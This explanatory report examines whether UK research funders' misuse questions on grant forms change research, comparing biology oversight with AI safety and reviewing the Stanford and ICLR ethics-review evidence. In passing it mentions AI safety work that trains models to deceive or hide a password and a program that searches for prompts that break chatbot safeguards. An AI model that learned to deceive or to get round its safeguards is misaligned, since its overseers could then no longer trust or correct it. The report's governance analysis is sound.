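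### Biology compared with AI

In their 2015 statement, BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome suggested that other disciplines could readily apply their approach. This is only partly true of AI, because British biologists also face laws and local checks that don't depend on what they write in a grant application. The government lists pathogens and toxins that terrorists could use, and regulates the sites that hold them. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, licenses work on certain animal pathogens. Teams that genetically modify organisms must assess the risks and work in a laboratory with suitable containment, and local safety committees can examine their plans.

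AI research appears to have no comparable legal list of dangerous models or attack methods, no licence requirement for universities that train models, and no standard equivalent of a biosafety committee. The gap between AI and the life sciences may be growing in the United States, where NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) includes a plan to strengthen biosafety committees and extend NIH's rules to all biohazards.

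How much this matters depends on what a project produces. Licences and containment mainly stop dangerous organisms from escaping or reaching people who would misuse them. The closest equivalent in AI safety is a model that a team has deliberately made harmful, and here the lack of rules is a weakness. If the team stores the model carelessly, there may be no inspector to notice, so the safeguards it promises on the grant form matter more.

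Biology's extra safeguards do much less to prevent the misuse of published knowledge than to prevent accidents. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* argues that safety regulation works very well when most of the risk is local, as with accidents. It can't do much about someone in another country who reads a paper and misuses it. Biologists and AI researchers both rely on the judgement of authors, funders and publishers to prevent that kind of misuse, and the record in biology isn't very reassuring.

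AI publications may be harder to handle than biological ones. Rappert notes that reproducing biological work takes practical skill, which slows down anyone who has only read the paper, whereas someone who downloads the prompt-searching program may only need to run it. On the other hand, a chatbot's developer can often fix a weakness before it becomes public. Biologists have occasionally tried to allow time for a remedy too. In 2013 researchers who reported a new form of botulinum toxin left its genetic sequence out of their paper and planned to withhold it until there was an antitoxin. An AI team could promise to withhold its program until developers had fixed the weaknesses it found, though this wouldn't protect people who had already downloaded a vulnerable model.

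UKRI could apply much of its biology policy to AI. It could ask for expert opinion, require a risk assessment and attach conditions to an AI grant, as it does for a virology grant. The duty to look for safer alternatives would suit AI particularly well. A team that wanted to study deception could train a model to hide a harmless password instead of a plan for a cyber-attack, and might learn nearly as much. Making funding depend on a local safety committee would be hardest to carry over, since most AI teams won't have one and UKRI would have to name another body. AISI has the expertise, but it also funds this kind of research, so it would be an awkward choice for its own grant holders.

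UKRI would also need to decide what counts as dangerous. A list of models or techniques would be clear, but it would probably go out of date faster than a list of pathogens. A list of outcomes, like the American one, would last longer, but scientists now complain that the American list is vague. UKRI's biology statement is a reasonable compromise, with a broad definition and concrete examples. An AI version might mention automated attacks on safeguards, models trained to deceive, and datasets of harmful instructions.

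Reviewers will probably flag a much larger share of AI safety proposals than Wellcome's reviewers did in biology. Most biologists never work with anything a terrorist would want, but many AI safety researchers build attacks to test defences. If a panel read several hundred such proposals and flagged none, the most likely explanation would be that it hadn't checked them for misuse risks.

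## Does the question change research, or is it box-ticking?

Some researchers change their plans when a panel discusses the risks with them before releasing the money. There is much less evidence that a written answer alone does this. UKRI's separate misuse question is too new to have a track record, so most of the evidence concerns broader questions about ethics and responsible innovation, and even that is limited. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework* (Rose, Shortland and colleagues, 2023) noted that little empirical work had tested whether training in responsible innovation changes what researchers design.

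### The charge against EPSRC

The most detailed criticism of EPSRC's policy comes partly from people who helped to create the policy and had little reason to exaggerate its failure. For *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 EPSRC staff and 13 UK academics. One interviewee said researchers may know the headings but treat the policy as "a tick box exercise", following its principles "without really living it". Another said researchers write about the social good of their work, "but it is only to get funding".

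Owen and colleagues also searched EPSRC's calls and applications for mentions of responsible innovation. From 2013 to early 2017, 58 of 299 calls mentioned it. Most of the 58 just pointed applicants to the framework, and only two explicitly linked it to how EPSRC would evaluate proposals. Fewer than 1.5% of applications in any year mentioned it. From 2009 to 2017, only eight applications for standard grants, where researchers choose their own topic, did so. A keyword search misses anyone who wrote about consequences in other words, but the numbers are very low for a policy that EPSRC expected all researchers to follow.

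This is better evidence against a voluntary policy than against a compulsory question. EPSRC mostly didn't ask the question in those years, whereas UKRI now includes ethics on the application form and has reviewers assess it. EPSRC made a similar change in its doctoral training centres. In 2013 it only encouraged them to teach responsible innovation, and three years later 3.5% reported specific training based on AREA. It made the training compulsory in its 2018 call.

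Complaints about box-ticking are older than UKRI's form and go well beyond EPSRC. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that ethics approval in general has become a "hurdle" for some researchers. The charge usually combines several complaints, each of which a funder could fix without fixing the others: applicants play down risks to win money, their answers are generic, reviewers can't judge them, nobody can foresee the harms so early, and nobody checks later.

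### The Stanford review

The closest thing to an experiment is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which started in 2020. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year. It worked like this:

1. Applicants to Stanford's AI institute attached a statement to their proposal. They described the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explained which design decisions would reduce them.
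2. The institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund on merit.
3. At least two academics read each of these, one from a relevant field and one with a different perspective, and rated their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. It passed some projects with comments and asked the other teams to respond.
5. The panel made its recommendation and the institute released the money. The panel could recommend against funding, but the institute had the final say.

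The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed teams to respond, and went back to three seed teams more than once. It eventually supported every project.

Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The 58% figure is very uncertain because there were so few respondents, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

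The interviews give a clearer picture of what "influenced" meant. Four of the 16 researchers could name a specific part of their project that they had changed. One engineer said the team might reorganise its whole approach around privacy, and another researcher changed how the project handled privacy and dual use. Six more expected the review to shape their work but were too early in their projects to say how. Five thought it had changed nothing.

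This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence of cause and effect. The survey had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand. Some had applied partly because of the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. The survey also left out the large grants, where the panel had pressed every team for more. The results rest on what researchers said about their plans, since nobody compared the finished research with the original proposals.

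The AI institute Stanford HAI (2024), writing with scholars from the review, reported that the review had since grown to cover over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects, second only to bias. Life-science funders and journals found a far lower share, but they were looking for serious danger, while Stanford counted any risk worth discussing. Stanford HAI described several cases but didn't report how many teams had changed their research.

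The institute still required the review in August 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call gave applicants two pages for the science and one for the ethics statement, and included the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. That gives applicants a good reason to take the statement seriously, but perhaps also a reason to be careful about what they admit.

### Do applicants play down the risks?

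Stanford's first applicants often named a possible harm and then argued that it was unlikely. Funders have sometimes encouraged this. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, argued that applicants had little incentive to mention negative impacts when funders' criteria mostly referred to public benefit, and UKRI was one of their examples. Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021), in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*, go further and argue that competing for project grants pushes researchers to violate the values in their own codes of conduct.

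Applicants to the European Commission left out many ethics issues. In *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals*, Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021) studied 4,936 successful proposals that had received ethics clearance with conditions. The applicants identified about 8,000 ethics issues, and the experts identified about 18,300. In the physical sciences and engineering, the experts found more than three times as many as the applicants did.

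These figures exaggerate the problem because the sample excludes the 42% of proposals that raised no issues or had already dealt with them properly. Most of the issues concerned matters such as human participants, personal data and work outside the EU, and relatively few concerned misuse. Buljan and colleagues blame a lack of awareness, not dishonesty, but an applicant who has never thought about fraudsters will still leave them out.

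For biology research, UKRI promises that declaring a risk won't prejudice the funding decision. This addresses the incentive to hide risks, provided applicants believe it. Stanford instead required applicants to say what they would do about each risk, so calling a risk unlikely was no longer enough.

Sometimes a risk really is small. One Stanford team wanted to build AI models for analysing satellite-style data on the environment. The team argued that the project would add little because authoritarian states could already collect enough data to train their own surveillance models. The panel pointed out that this assumed malicious users would prefer other datasets. A reviewer who reads only the form can't easily tell whether such an argument is honest or an excuse, but can ask for supporting evidence.

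### Are the answers generic?

Many assessments are probably box-ticking, partly because of the questions funders ask. One of Owen and colleagues' interviewees thought a "lack of imagination" was among the biggest barriers, even for researchers who liked the policy. At Stanford, a team developing workplace stress sensors recognised that oppressive employers might use them, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting, the team wrote mostly about protecting its data and agreed to explain the privacy features in all its papers. This went further than its first promise, but wouldn't stop an employer from buying the sensors.

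Several Stanford researchers said the prompt was too vague and asked for examples. Stanford now provides a template with questions about who could suffer and what could go wrong. UKRI could easily do the same for AI. The danger is that statements become "template-y", as one researcher put it.

Language models make it harder to judge whether the question changes research. An applicant can ask a chatbot for a misuser, a harm and a mitigation for every output, and get a fluent answer in seconds. This may well help a team think of misuses it would have missed, but a detailed answer is now much weaker evidence that somebody spent time on the problem. It isn't clear how many applicants draft their misuse answers this way. Reviewers can still learn something from promises that cost money or restrict the team, such as 20 days of staff time or a limit on who can use a model, because the team has to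 keep them whoever wrote the text.

### Can reviewers judge them?

An EPSRC employee told Owen and colleagues that research quality came first and that EPSRC was unlikely to ask a social scientist to review an application "for such a small element". This was before UKRI introduced its current form, but UKRI still doesn't promise that any reviewer will know about misuse.

Computer security, where researchers also build attacks, has a similar problem. According to *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), review boards were the most common reason researchers considered ethics, but rarely made them think about it deeply. Some researchers outside the United States had no board to consult. Participants in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of security conferences, suggested adding philosophers and sociologists to the conferences' ethics committees.

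The best reply is that Stanford's mixed panel raised at least one new issue in 26 of the 35 seed proposals, including 18 of the 25 that it passed without asking for a response. Nobody measured how important these issues were. A philosopher reviewing the prompt-searching program might ask good questions about who bears the risk, but the review also needs someone who knows what attackers can already do, so Stanford's practice of pairing a specialist with an outsider seems sensible.

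Applicants can also pay for some of the expertise. EPSRC's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* tells them to consider requesting money for training, public dialogue or social science collaborators. An adviser paid by the team is less independent than a reviewer, but can help throughout the project.

### Can anyone foresee misuse this early?

American research universities are sceptical. COGR's *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024) describes predicting what an "unknown malfeasor" might do with basic research as an "impossible task". This is roughly right for a theorem about how neural networks learn.

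The box-ticking criticism is less convincing when a tool has an obvious harmful use. One Stanford team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the prompt helped the researchers realise that somebody could use the algorithm to develop poisons. They proposed to monitor its use, and the panel encouraged them to do more. They then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for more advice. As a result, the panel began work on a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

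Researchers can also still change the plan if the questions come early. One Stanford interviewee said the panel's concerns might have changed the project, but the team had already collected its data.

AI conferences are an example of asking these questions late, after the research is done. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work in their papers. Analyses by Priyanka Nanayakkara, Carolyn Ashurst and others found that authors varied in how they discussed harms and limitations. NeurIPS then replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Under new ethics guidelines in 2021, it accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one.

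Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether this kind of review changes the research. They used papers from ICLR, another large AI conference, where reviewers can flag ethical concerns. They found 446 papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn after a flag, and that had later appeared elsewhere, and compared the versions:

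| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 17% includes teams that added safety tests, removed personal identifiers or restricted access to data, though some may have done so for other reasons. But the method misses authors who dropped a project because of a flag, and some flags were presumably mistaken. The result is also weak evidence about misuse specifically, because the flags covered six kinds of concern. Even so, 17% is low, and grant funders have a better chance of changing research because they ask before the work begins.

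### Does anyone check later?

Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. Grant applicants face a similar temptation, because they have strong reason to promise a mitigation before the funding decision and much less reason to spend money on it afterwards.

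Funders can attach obligations to a grant, and the European Commission does so routinely. In its Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and training networks, over 99% of the experts' ethics requirements fell due after the grant agreement, compared with 26% for European Research Council grants. The experts required an independent ethics adviser for about 9% of the proposals. These figures do not measure whether researchers complied.

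UKRI may find it hard to keep track of the mitigations that applicants promise. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) found that UKRI had broadly good administrative data on individual grants but poor data across its whole portfolio. It did not routinely track centrally which strategic areas its councils planned to fund. A new grant management system, which UKRI expected to be fully working in 2026, could help if it records mitigations in a form that staff can search.

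### Is the question a burden?

Some critics worry more about the time the answers take than about whether they are empty. Owen and colleagues found that academics often saw responsible innovation as an extra burden with no career reward, and that EPSRC had added it to universities' existing duties without removing any. The government was worried enough about research bureaucracy in general to commission an independent review, which Adam Tickell completed in 2022.

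The cost of one question is probably small. A Stanford engineer described the team spending two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology. UKRI decided on 28,866 applications in 2023–24. If every applicant team had spent two hours of one person's time on misuse, the total would have been about 58,000 hours, or 35 working years. At £100 an hour, this comes to under £6 million, roughly 0.1% of the £6.0 billion that UKRI spent on grants that year. The estimate leaves out reviewers' time, but it also counts many applicants who could mark the question as not relevant. The main problem is the combined burden on applicants, who have to answer every such question, even though each looks minor on its own.

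Deterring researchers could do much more harm. COGR warns that extra requirements may discourage scientists from any research that poses a risk, or push them towards companies, which face fewer rules. It offers no data, and good data would be hard to get because researchers who are put off never apply. Stanford's survey can't show whether this happens either, because it covered only people the institute already wanted to fund.

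AI safety would suffer more than most fields, because much of the work is risky by design. One Stanford engineer thought ethical concerns about a project's outcome could make it "even more important" to study. A reviewer who marks down every team that admits to building attacks would select against the people doing the most relevant work. COGR suggests requiring detailed answers only in higher-risk programmes, with a standard statement for everyone else and space to declare anything unusual. That would suit UKRI quite well, and would stop applicants in AI safety calls from deciding for themselves that misuse isn't relevant.

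### Proposed repairs

| Repair | Complaint it would answer | Evidence so far | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion with a panel before the money arrives | Applicants play down risks or write generic answers | Four of 16 Stanford interviewees named a specific change | Takes a lot of experts' time |
| Review at milestones | Harms are hard to foresee, and nobody checks later | The European Commission sets conditions after the award, but compliance is unclear | The funder needs staff and good records |
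| Paid specialist reviewer | Ordinary reviewers lack expertise | Stanford's panel found new issues in 26 of 35 proposals, though its members weren't all misuse specialists | Few people know both the technology and its misusers |
| Published statistics | Outsiders can't tell whether answers affect anything | Little direct evidence of an effect on research | Funders might chase a number |

Panel discussion has the best support, and it would also make a chatbot-written answer less useful, since the team would have to defend it. It can still turn into paperwork: one Stanford researcher felt that the last round of written replies was "busy work" that wouldn't change the design, and Bernstein and colleagues suggested short meetings instead. UKRI couldn't hold discussions for 28,866 applications, but it could for shortlisted projects in a few AI safety calls, especially if staff first removed the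 low-risk ones, which Bernstein and colleagues thought would halve their panel's work. This would be easier still for AISI, whose research sponsors already spend weeks talking to shortlisted teams.

Milestone reviews would suit projects whose risks depend on the results. For the prompt-searching program, the best time to decide whether to publish the code is after the team has tested it on real chatbots. Stanford planned to ask for yearly updates on its ethics statements. In the 2026 call, however, the institute asks for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, and doesn't mention the promised mitigations.

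Stanford HAI recommends adding one or two specialist reviewers to an existing panel, which it thinks may take less time than setting up a separate one. Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that authors should confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Funders could similarly ask applicants to disclose any misuse concern a previous reviewer raised and say what they did about it.

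UKRI could use statistics to find out whether the other fixes work, though they wouldn't improve any answer directly. The most useful figure would be the number of teams that changed their plans after a reviewer raised misuse. UKRI could also run a trial in which a random half of the shortlisted teams in a call have a panel discussion, then compare what the two halves built and released.
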